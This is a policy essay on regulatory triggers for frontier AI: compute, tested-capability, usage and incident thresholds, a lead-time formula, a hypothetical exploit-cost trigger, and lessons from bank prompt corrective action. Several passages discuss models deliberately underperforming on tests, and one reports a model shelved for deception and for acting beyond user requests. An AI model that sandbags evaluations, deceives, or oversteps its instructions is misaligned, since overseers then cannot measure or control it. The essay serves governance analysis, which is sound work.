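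*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes regulating frontier companies instead of individual models. This would cover all of a company's models, including those it uses only internally. California's revenue test is a small step in this direction. But this approach could miss a small company that adapts another company's powerful model. Computation is probably most useful for choosing which models to test.

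### Tested capability

Testing is a more direct way to find out whether a model can do something dangerous. The main rules triggered by test results are the developers' own safety policies. These are voluntary, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets separate "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have adequate safeguards during development,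 and must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

OpenAI decides in advance which scores on automated tests indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. Reaching one of these scores starts a review but does not itself impose a restriction. An internal safety group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Under certain conditions, OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

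Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds but doesn't fix the tests for them in advance. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns automated research. None covers cyberattacks. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

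The research threshold shows how hard a capability can be to define. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic revised this wording in April and again in July. Under the current version, AI could greatly speed up research without meeting the second test if something else slowed overall progress by as much.

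Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets critical capability levels in areas that include weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* requires the company to assess a model that reaches a tracked level and apply proportionate safeguards before it reaches a critical level. This design is sensible because the company can act early without yet imposing its strictest measures.

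Tests miss skills that nobody thought to look for, and they can overrate a model that has already seen the answers. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks on known flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company suspected that the training data included the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the engine that runs code in Chrome. Astra still did much better than its predecessor on the new test.

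A capability test can't give warning until the model is at least partly trained. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and it released the model on 3 September.

### Scale of use

Under the AI Act, the Commission also considers a model's reach when deciding whether the model poses a systemic risk. It presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access. It weighs this with other criteria, so passing 10,000 doesn't automatically impose new duties. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reports that the Commission's research centre has studied reach as a measure of risk.

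A trigger based on the number of users suits harms that grow with use, such as the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. It works badly for attacks that a single person can carry out, and it misses models that only the developer's staff use. It also applies to popular models that do no particular harm, and it gives no warning before release.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, scores a model by multiplying its training computation by ratings between 0 and 1 for autonomy and reach. A highly capable model with no outside connections would then score almost zero, even though its developer could connect it very quickly. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach rating for the most capable models.

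### Incidents

Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, according to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). Developers have 24 hours if anyone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law doesn't specify any restriction that would follow a report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

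An incident is often better evidence than a test because something has actually happened, but the developer has to notice it first. Anthropic took seven months to find one of its models' break-ins, and under a rule requiring a report within 15 days of discovery, a report two weeks after that would have been on time. An incident can also cause a false alarm if the real fault had little to do with the model, such as a badly configured network.

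A trigger set off only by actual injuries comes too late when the harm is irreversible. Counting near misses helps, as it did when California banned Waymo's cars from freeways before anyone was hurt.

| Kind of trigger | Example in force in 2026 | What it misses | What it catches wrongly | When it warns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 10²⁵ operations in the EU, 10²⁶ in California | Efficient or adapted models, and extra computation during use | Large models with no dangerous skills | Before training |
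| Tested capability | Developers' safety policies | Skills that nobody tests or that the model hides | Models that have seen the answers | During or after training |
| Scale of use | 10,000 business users in the EU | Internal models, private copies and lone attackers | Popular, harmless models | After release |
| Incidents | California's 15-day reports | Harm that nobody notices | Accidents with other causes | After harm, or after a near miss |

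Mehta recommends setting the basic level of precaution from averages over recent weeks or months, and tightening the rules at once after a dangerous test result.

### The lead-time rule

A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a measure of capability doubles every *D* months, and tightening the rules takes *L* months. If the measure stands at *T* when it sets off the trigger, it will have reached *T* × 2^(*L*/*D*) by the time the new rules take effect. That must be no higher than the dangerous level, *H*, so

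*T* ≤ *H* / 2^(*L*/*D*).

If measured capability doubles every four months and tightening the rules takes a year, it will double three times before the tighter rules take effect. The threshold that triggers them can therefore be no higher than one-eighth of the dangerous level.

*L* has to include every delay, starting with the wait for the next test. If a regulator tests every three months, takes one month to confirm a result and needs two more to apply the restriction, *L* is six months.

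One way to estimate *D* is from the decline in the computation needed for a given capability, described in *The Closing Window*. If a developer needs only a third as much computation for the same result, its existing computers provide three times as much "effective computation". Efficiency gains of 3 to 60 times a year therefore double effective computation every two to eight months, even without new chips. An illustration in Anthropic's policy combines a threefold gain in efficiency with a threefold increase in computation, which multiplies effective computation by nine in a year and doubles it about every four months.

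The table gives the highest safe threshold as a share of the dangerous level.

| Time needed to tighten the rules | Capability grows 3-fold a year | 8-fold a year (*D* = 4) | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 84% | 71% |
| 6 months | 58% | 35% | 13% |
| 12 months | 33% | 12.5% | 1.7% |
| 30 months | 6.4% | 0.6% | 0.004% |

The bottom row shows an unprepared government that needs 30 months to pass and enforce a law. Its threshold would have to be so low that ordinary models would reach it. Shortening the delay is therefore usually better than lowering the threshold, which strengthens Winter and Bullock's case for preparing agencies early.

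Extrapolating these growth rates is risky. The estimates describe past progress in general, and models' abilities in hacking or biology may improve at a different speed. Doubling a model's effective computation also doesn't make it twice as dangerous. Anthropic's earlier policy kept a sixfold buffer between current models and its thresholds. If the buffer was measured in effective computation, it would have given five to 20 months of warning. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large it should be.

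Progress may also speed up. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, a threshold set at one-eighth of the dangerous level would give six months of warning instead of twelve.

The rule also needs a measure that can keep doubling, unlike a percentage score. OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a hacking exercise between August and November 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), so the score could not double again. A regulator could instead measure the cost of an attack or the length of the tasks the model can complete.

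### Allowing for measurement error

The rule so far assumes that tests measure a model's capability exactly. If they might reveal only half of it, the threshold has to be halved, which in the main example lowers it from one-eighth of the dangerous level to one-sixteenth.

Some of the error is random. Suppose a model is dangerous if it can exploit 50% of flaws of a certain kind, and testers try it on 100 of them. A model at exactly that level would score below 50% about half the time. Lowering the threshold to 42% would catch it 95% of the time. With 1,000 flaws the random error is smaller, so 47% would be enough.

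Other errors nearly always make the model look weaker than it is. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Limited access has a similar effect. Mehta suggests counting an hour of testing at full weight if the tester can examine the model's internals, but at only a fifth if the tester has nothing more than the ordinary public interface. (He describes the weights as placeholders.)

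Independent testers need enough staff as well as access. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's new powers began. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November, in which four outside organisations assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company.

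A model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly is much harder to allow for. Asking more questions reduces random error, but the model can deliberately fail those too. The options in OpenAI's framework are to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Training computation is one basis for that limit. If a model does much worse than others trained with similar resources, a regulator could investigate the low score instead of relaxing the rules.

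### A trigger for help with cyberattacks

The following trigger is for a government that already has the legal power to restrict a model. It is based on the average computing cost of an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to break into a system. This cost can keep halving, and it includes the computation a model uses while it works, which thresholds based on training computation leave out.

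Suppose experts decide that exploits become dangerously cheap at $1,000 each. Because this measure falls as models improve, the lead-time rule multiplies instead of dividing. If costs halve every four months and tightening takes three, the threshold must be at least $1,680. Doubling that, in case tests reveal only half of the model's ability, gives $3,360, which the government rounds up to $3,500. (All of these figures are invented.)

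| Part | What the rule states |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Average computing cost per working exploit, including failed attempts, on 100 serious flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. The model has the best available tools, no safeguards and no human help. |
| Threshold | $3,500 or less, at fixed reference prices for computing |
| Who measures, and how often | The government's testing institute: before release, every two months during development and use, and after any major change to the model or its tools. Each test takes up to two weeks. |
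| Required action | The developer runs the model internally only in isolated, monitored systems, gives advanced hacking functions only to vetted defenders, and does not publish the weights. |
| Deadline | Three days for internal controls and two weeks for everything else |
| If nobody acts | The restrictions take effect automatically. A model with no up-to-date test counts as having reached the threshold. |
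| How it ends | Limits on access end if exploits cost at least $35,000 each in two tests in a row with the safeguards on, while experts try to get past them. Publishing the weights needs a separate decision. |

The two months between tests, two weeks of testing and two weeks to act add up to the three months in the calculation. The $1,000 figure is the least certain, because nobody knows exactly how cheap exploits must become before attacks increase sharply. Prices on the criminal market for exploits would help to check it. Some models may already have passed the threshold, in which case the restrictions would apply from the first day.

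#### Gaming

A developer could submit a weakened version of its model, or hold back its best tools until after the test. The institute can make this harder by testing the version customers use, at unannounced times. A developer could also sell several models that are weak separately but effective together, so the institute should test them in combination. The rule fixes the price of computing so that a developer can't make exploits look expensive by charging more for its machines.

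Removing hacking material from the training data, as Moonshot did, would also raise the measured cost. This is a welcome response for a hosted model because it makes the model less dangerous. For an open-weight model, the institute should try to train the skill back in before accepting the result.

A single cut-off also gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. A model that produces exploits for $3,600 each would face no restrictions, though it is hardly safer than one that produces them for $3,500. The government could add a milder stage at $7,000, with extra monitoring but no limits on customers, similar to Google DeepMind's tracked levels.

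#### False alarms

Suppose the institute runs 120 tests a year on models that are not dangerous, and 2% of the tests wrongly reach the threshold, which makes two or three false alarms a year. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm the result would cut this to about one in 20 years. But if each test catches 90% of dangerous models, requiring both would catch only 81%. A better rule would restrict the model when the first test reaches the threshold and lift the restriction if the second does not confirm it, so that a false alarm restricts a model for weeks instead of months.

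OpenAI now uses a similar default internally. When its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

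Even a correctly activated trigger places a burden on people doing legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt defensive security work and some tasks with no obvious connection to security. If vetting defenders is slow, the trigger could also delay security repairs that would reduce the danger the model poses.

#### Capabilities that appear suddenly

The lead-time rule assumes that capability rises smoothly enough for someone to notice it between the threshold and the dangerous level. OpenAI had rated Astra's predecessor as High, but after only a few days of tests on Astra, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). If one training run cut the cost of an exploit from $20,000 to $500, the model could pass both levels before anyone tested it. A cost threshold high enough to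 give warning would also have caught the previous model.

The default for untested models protects better against such a jump. A new model is treated as having reached the threshold until the institute has tested it, so it stays in isolated systems and away from the public. The trigger therefore works like strict-first regulation for new models. Testing partly trained versions would shorten the wait and could reveal a jump before training ends.

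Outsiders can also cause a jump after a model's release by building a better tool for it. The two-week deadline would still work for a hosted model but not for an open-weight one, so the decision to publish weights needs a margin large enough for tools that nobody has built yet.

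## Whether triggers bind when they are reached

A government that fixes a trigger in advance is promising to act later, when keeping the promise may hurt. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the example of a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain. The government can announce that it will never pay for flood defences, but once people have built houses there, paying for the defences is better than letting the houses flood. Builders who expect this will ignore the announcement.

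Triggers for AI face the same commitment problem. Suppose the London savings agent has two million customers when its error rate reaches the threshold of one transfer in 50,000. The company blames a bank's computer failure and asks for another month of data. Customers have bills due, and the minister for technology has just praised the company in a speech. These are all respectable reasons to wait. In theory, Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive limit gives a regulator no reason to relent, but their model doesn't include political pressure on the regulator.

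### Prompt corrective action for banks

The closest precedent is an American law on failing banks. In the 1980s, regulators sometimes let insolvent banks keep operating in the hope that they would recover. GAO, Congress's auditing office, sampled 72 cases and reported in 1991 that regulators should have been tougher in 37 of them. They had often known the cause of a bank's problems but left it uncorrected.

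Congress passed a law that year to force regulators to act sooner. The law relies on a bank's capital, which is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts. Regulators must place each bank in one of five categories and take harsher measures as its capital falls, a procedure called prompt corrective action. The table gives the simplest of the capital ratios that applied during the 2008 crisis, as listed in GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). Banks also had to meet ratios that gave more weight to risky assets.

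| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Less than 4% | The bank must produce a plan to restore its capital and faces limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Less than 3% | Limits on executives' bonuses; regulators can have managers dismissed |
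| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

Suppose a bank has assets of $1,000 million and debts of $950 million, so its capital is $50 million, or 5% of its assets. If it writes off $15 million of bad loans, its capital falls to about 3.6% of its assets and it must produce a plan. If it writes off $31 million, the ratio falls to just under 2%. If its accounts are right, the bank still has $19 million of capital, and regulators can close it without any loss to depositors or to the government fund that insures them.

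### What happened after 2008

The banks' accounts were usually wrong. Between 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest capital categories, and 270 of them failed. GAO found that all 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without first entering these categories, and their median loss was 29.1%. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, prompt corrective action seemed to have reduced losses by one to three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

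The main problem was that capital falls late, because borrowers stop paying before the bank recognises the loss. In early 2007, banks that would later fail already had twice the share of bad loans that healthy banks had, though most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. Regulators had put more than 80% of the failed banks they reviewed on a watch list in the two years before failure, typically about 21 months ahead. But in many cases they took no enforcement action, or acted only days before the bank failed or reached the trigger. GAO had warned in its 1991 report that capital was a lagging indicator, so this weakness was known when Congress chose the measure.

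The threshold for closure was also far too low. Balla, Mazur and colleagues (2017) estimate in *A Comparison of Small Bank Failures and FDIC Losses* that a failed bank's assets are typically worth 75% to 85% of their book value. At 80%, the $969 million of assets in the example would bring in $775 million, about $175 million less than the bank's debts of $950 million. The bank would have needed capital of around 20% of its assets, rather than 2%, to be closed without a loss.

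The law probably did some good before banks reached the trigger. Balla and colleagues found that 5.7% of commercial banks failed between 2007 and 2013, compared with 7.6% between 1986 and 1992, even though the later recession was worse. Banks had entered the later crisis with more capital, and officials told GAO that many kept extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. Federal regulators also said the law helped state regulators close banks when there was pressure to wait. But average losses on failed banks rose from 21.0% to 26.3% of assets minus the capital shown in the accounts. The law may therefore have been more effective at getting banks to avoid the thresholds than at limiting losses after they crossed them.

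#### Who produces the number

A rule that requires action when a number reaches a threshold still leaves plenty of discretion over how that number is calculated. Balla and colleagues found that interest a bank had counted as income but not yet received predicted both bank failure and larger losses. A bank can use such interest to hide loans that borrowers have stopped repaying.

Examinations can lead banks to correct the capital figures they report. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), a study of American bank examinations between 2000 and 2023, finds that corrections made after examinations explain up to half of the fall in failing banks' capital in the five years before they failed. Whether a bank reaches a capital trigger therefore depends partly on how thoroughly examiners check its figures.

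One study measured the effect of strictness by looking at banks where federal and state examiners take turns, since federal examiners are generally stricter. The timing of these turns partly determined which kind of examiner a bank had early in the 2008 crisis. Banks with stricter examiners were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail during the crisis, and regulators closed them about a year sooner. Their failures cost the insurance fund around 9% less relative to assets. But these banks also lent less, including to kinds of borrowers who had mostly kept up their payments, so early action also did some harm.

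Correia and colleagues report that only about a quarter of failing banks were subject to prompt corrective action, whereas GAO found that 270 of 295 failed banks had first fallen below the capital thresholds. The two figures cover different periods, and the first is based on enforcement actions while the second is based on capital levels. A bank can fall below a threshold and fail before regulators take formal action, particularly when it collapses within a few months.

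### The banks that failed with plenty of capital

Capital thresholds gave no warning before Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had a capital ratio of 12% on one standard risk-weighted measure, above the average for similar banks. Signature's ratio was 10%. The failures cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024).

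Both banks had grown very fast and relied heavily on deposits too large to be fully insured, which worried customers withdraw quickly. In 2018, examiners raised concerns about Signature's plans for a cash shortage, and those concerns were still open when it failed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), Signature's main federal regulator, took enforcement action the day before the bank closed. The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in July 2022 and hadn't finished it when the bank failed eight months later.

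Federal Reserve officials defended their discretion, saying it lets examiners respond to each bank's circumstances and to new risks. GAO replied that the Federal Reserve's procedures gave examiners no measurable point at which to act. For example, examiners were supposed to consider how many concerns were open, but the procedures set no threshold.

In 2011 GAO recommended triggers based on more than capital. The regulators set up a working group and decided not to ask Congress for them. FDIC officials later reasonably objected that the next crisis might not have the same warning signs as past ones. In 2024 GAO took the recommendation, which it lists as open, to Congress. An earlier law had directed the Federal Reserve to write early-warning rules for large banks. The Federal Reserve proposed rules in 2012 but never finalised them, so regulators can fail to create triggers even when the law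 requires them to.

### Four ways to write the law

A trigger can have four kinds of legal effect, which differ mainly in what happens while officials hesitate.

| Legal design | If the regulator does nothing | Who bears the burden of delay? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion to act | The activity continues | The public | Federal Reserve action on concerns other than capital |
| Duty to act | The activity continues, but the regulator is breaking the law | The public, until someone makes the regulator act | Prompt corrective action |
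| Permission that expires unless renewed | The activity stops on a fixed date | The firm and its customers | A British financial sandbox test |
| Automatic restriction | The restriction takes effect | The firm and its customers, until the regulator lifts it | The cost-of-exploit trigger described earlier |

Discretion is the most flexible design, but also the easiest to weaken without changing the law. Banking Dive reports that researchers questioned the Federal Reserve's move towards principles that would raise the threshold for enforcement and defer more to banks' own view of whether they had fixed a problem. Mehta suggests a form of "guided discretion" for AI, in which a regulator keeps the final decision but must respond publicly when a published index of AI progress rises. The regulator could still delay, but doing so would be embarrassing.

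A duty to act gives officials some protection from political pressure, because they can say they have no choice. It works best when a court or an auditor can tell whether the condition has been met and has time to enforce the duty. Large firms may still get special treatment, and there are only a few frontier developers, most of them very large. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time.

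Unlike the other designs, expiry doesn't depend on choosing the right measure. Silicon Valley Bank passed its capital tests, but if it had needed to justify its permission each year, it might have struggled to explain why its liquidity problems were still unresolved. But renewal can become routine. EU approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to expire in December 2022, but the safety review was late, so the European Commission extended the approval for a year. This was fair to the manufacturers, who had not caused the delay, but it put the burden of the delay back on the public.

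An automatic restriction is already in force while the evidence is disputed, so the developer wants a quick answer and has a reason to hand over its data. When officials have discretion over whether to impose a restriction, the developer instead gains from every extra month of argument. The suspension of Cruise's driverless permits had a similar effect to an automatic restriction once Californian officials had chosen to impose it.

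Governments can combine these designs. For example, permission to run a frontier model might expire every year, and a dangerous test result might restrict the model in the meantime.

### How developers revised their own rules

Developers' safety policies offer some evidence about whether commitments hold, because the company that made a commitment can rewrite it. Developers made several changes to their policies as models were approaching the relevant thresholds.

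Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with weapons. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard those safeguards had to meet, so the standard no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the systems that process the model's weights. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped and others continued.

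OpenAI made a comparable change in April 2025, when it added the provision that lets it relax safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without them. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a main risk category. Three months later, it treated a product as having High capability in biology for the first time. OpenAI announced another revision in August 2026, the same month it said Astra might have reached Critical capability in cybersecurity.

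This timing doesn't prove bad faith. Developers learn most about a threshold as they approach it, and some revisions have made policies stricter, as when Google DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels in 2026. A useful test is whether the new wording permits something the old wording would have forbidden for a model the company already has. Anthropic's 2025 change to its security standard probably fails that test, since the old standard would have required more protection for Opus 4.

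One remedy would be to delay the effect of any weaker rule. The US Constitution similarly delays changes to congressional pay until after the next election. A developer could apply weaker safeguards only to models whose training starts after the change, but could still apply stricter ones immediately.

#### What happened when Astra reached the threshold

OpenAI's policy affected how the company handled Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that OpenAI slowed work on the model when it announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level. ANI's *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company paused some internal activities, tightened security and expanded its tests. By 2 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached Critical, according to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra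 Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*.

OpenAI released Astra the next day, with limits on its most powerful hacking functions. The policy allowed the release because OpenAI judged its safeguards adequate. The trigger changed the company's behaviour for several weeks and led to safeguards that remained after the release. But OpenAI wanted to release the model and also decided whether the conditions had been met, so the trigger did not settle whether a model this capable should be public.

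### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI went further, confirming that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. The model had also gone beyond what users asked without checking back for instructions, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

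OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 after a bad test, even though it had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a product because of test results. A company that treated its tests as a formality would probably have released the model.

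The decision is weaker evidence that a trigger can bind. The thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concern dangerous capabilities, whereas this model failed on its behaviour, and OpenAI had not published a score at which it would cancel a release. The company used its discretion cautiously. Outsiders can't tell how close the decision was, or whether OpenAI would make it again if a rival were about to overtake it.

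The circumstances also made restraint easier than it might be next time. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two smaller models the week before the cancellation, so its customers lost only an upgrade they had never used. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses already depend on would be a much harder test of its commitment.

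### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day after OpenAI confirmed its decision, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all kinds of AI.) The White House announced deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

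Fixed dates are better than a general promise to be careful, because anyone can see whether a company has missed one. But the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards on the controls they may have to check. Hiring an auditor also wouldn't trigger restrictions on a model unless the companies agreed which findings would stop a release and who could enforce that.

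### What governments can enforce

California, New York and the EU all have laws on frontier models, but with very different powers. Winter and Bullock describe the two American laws as transparency laws, which require developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risks.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the policies they publish, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but only in its current wording. A developer can weaken its policy as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't let the state stop a release, and $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

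New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when the state will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the part of the law closest to a binding trigger, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it.

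The European Commission has much stronger powers. If its evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company with turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million. But the AI Act says the Commission "may" take these steps, which leaves it discretion. Only the reporting and safety duties start automatically when a model passes the computing threshold, and a developer can try to show that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category.

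Mehta points out that neither the US federal government's AI testing centre nor its export control bureau has a mandate to enforce AI incident reporting. The government still quickly issued an order against Fable 5, but it had not published in advance what would trigger one, so developers could not rely on it to treat their rivals the same way.

### The case against automatic rules

Automatic restrictions can do serious damage when the test that triggers them is wrong. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If one model in 20 is dangerous, about 70% of flagged models are dangerous. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, the figure is about 4%, so nearly every restriction is a mistake. Restricting every flagged model would then be worthwhile only if the harm prevented by restricting a dangerous model were more than about 23 times the harm caused by each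 restriction.

People may also change their behaviour because they can see a restriction coming. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes if the market fell by 5% and ended trading for the day if it fell by 7%. Regulators suspended the rule after it closed the market on two of its first four days. Investors had apparently rushed to sell before they lost the chance. Developers might similarly rush to publish a model's weights if they expected its next test to trigger a restriction.

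In a related complaint, an industry group told GAO that when the economy weakens, prompt corrective action forces many banks to rebuild their capital at the same time, just when they need to use it. An AI trigger could likewise restrict several developers' models at once if a new hacking technique made all of them more dangerous. Safety might require this, but it could also leave defenders without their best tools during a wave of attacks.

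A rule with automatic consequences gives firms a strong reason to manipulate the measure that triggers them. Banks had a way to hide bad loans, and an AI developer could train a model to do badly on the official test without making it safer.

The best response to the danger of misfires is to impose light restrictions and review the decision quickly. American stock exchanges also pause trading for 15 minutes after a large fall, but they pause at 7% and 13% and close for the day only at 20%. They used the first pause four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. The wider gaps gave investors time to think before the next limit, whereas only two percentage points separated China's pause from its closure.

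For AI, a first test result could trigger a two-week suspension of a model's advanced hacking functions, with vetted defenders keeping access. An independent panel would then have to confirm or lift the restriction. The law would also need to specify what happens if the panel misses its deadline. Letting the restriction lapse is reasonable when mistakes can be reversed, as with misdirected payments. A ban on publishing the weights should stay in place until the panel decides, because published weights cannot be recalled.

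Manipulation is harder to deal with. Mehta recommends averages over time, which are harder to game than a single cut-off. Independent inspection seems to matter at least as much, judging by how often bank examiners made failing banks correct their accounts. A government that wants an automatic rule therefore still needs skilled staff who have access to the model and can check that the number that triggers the restriction is accurate.
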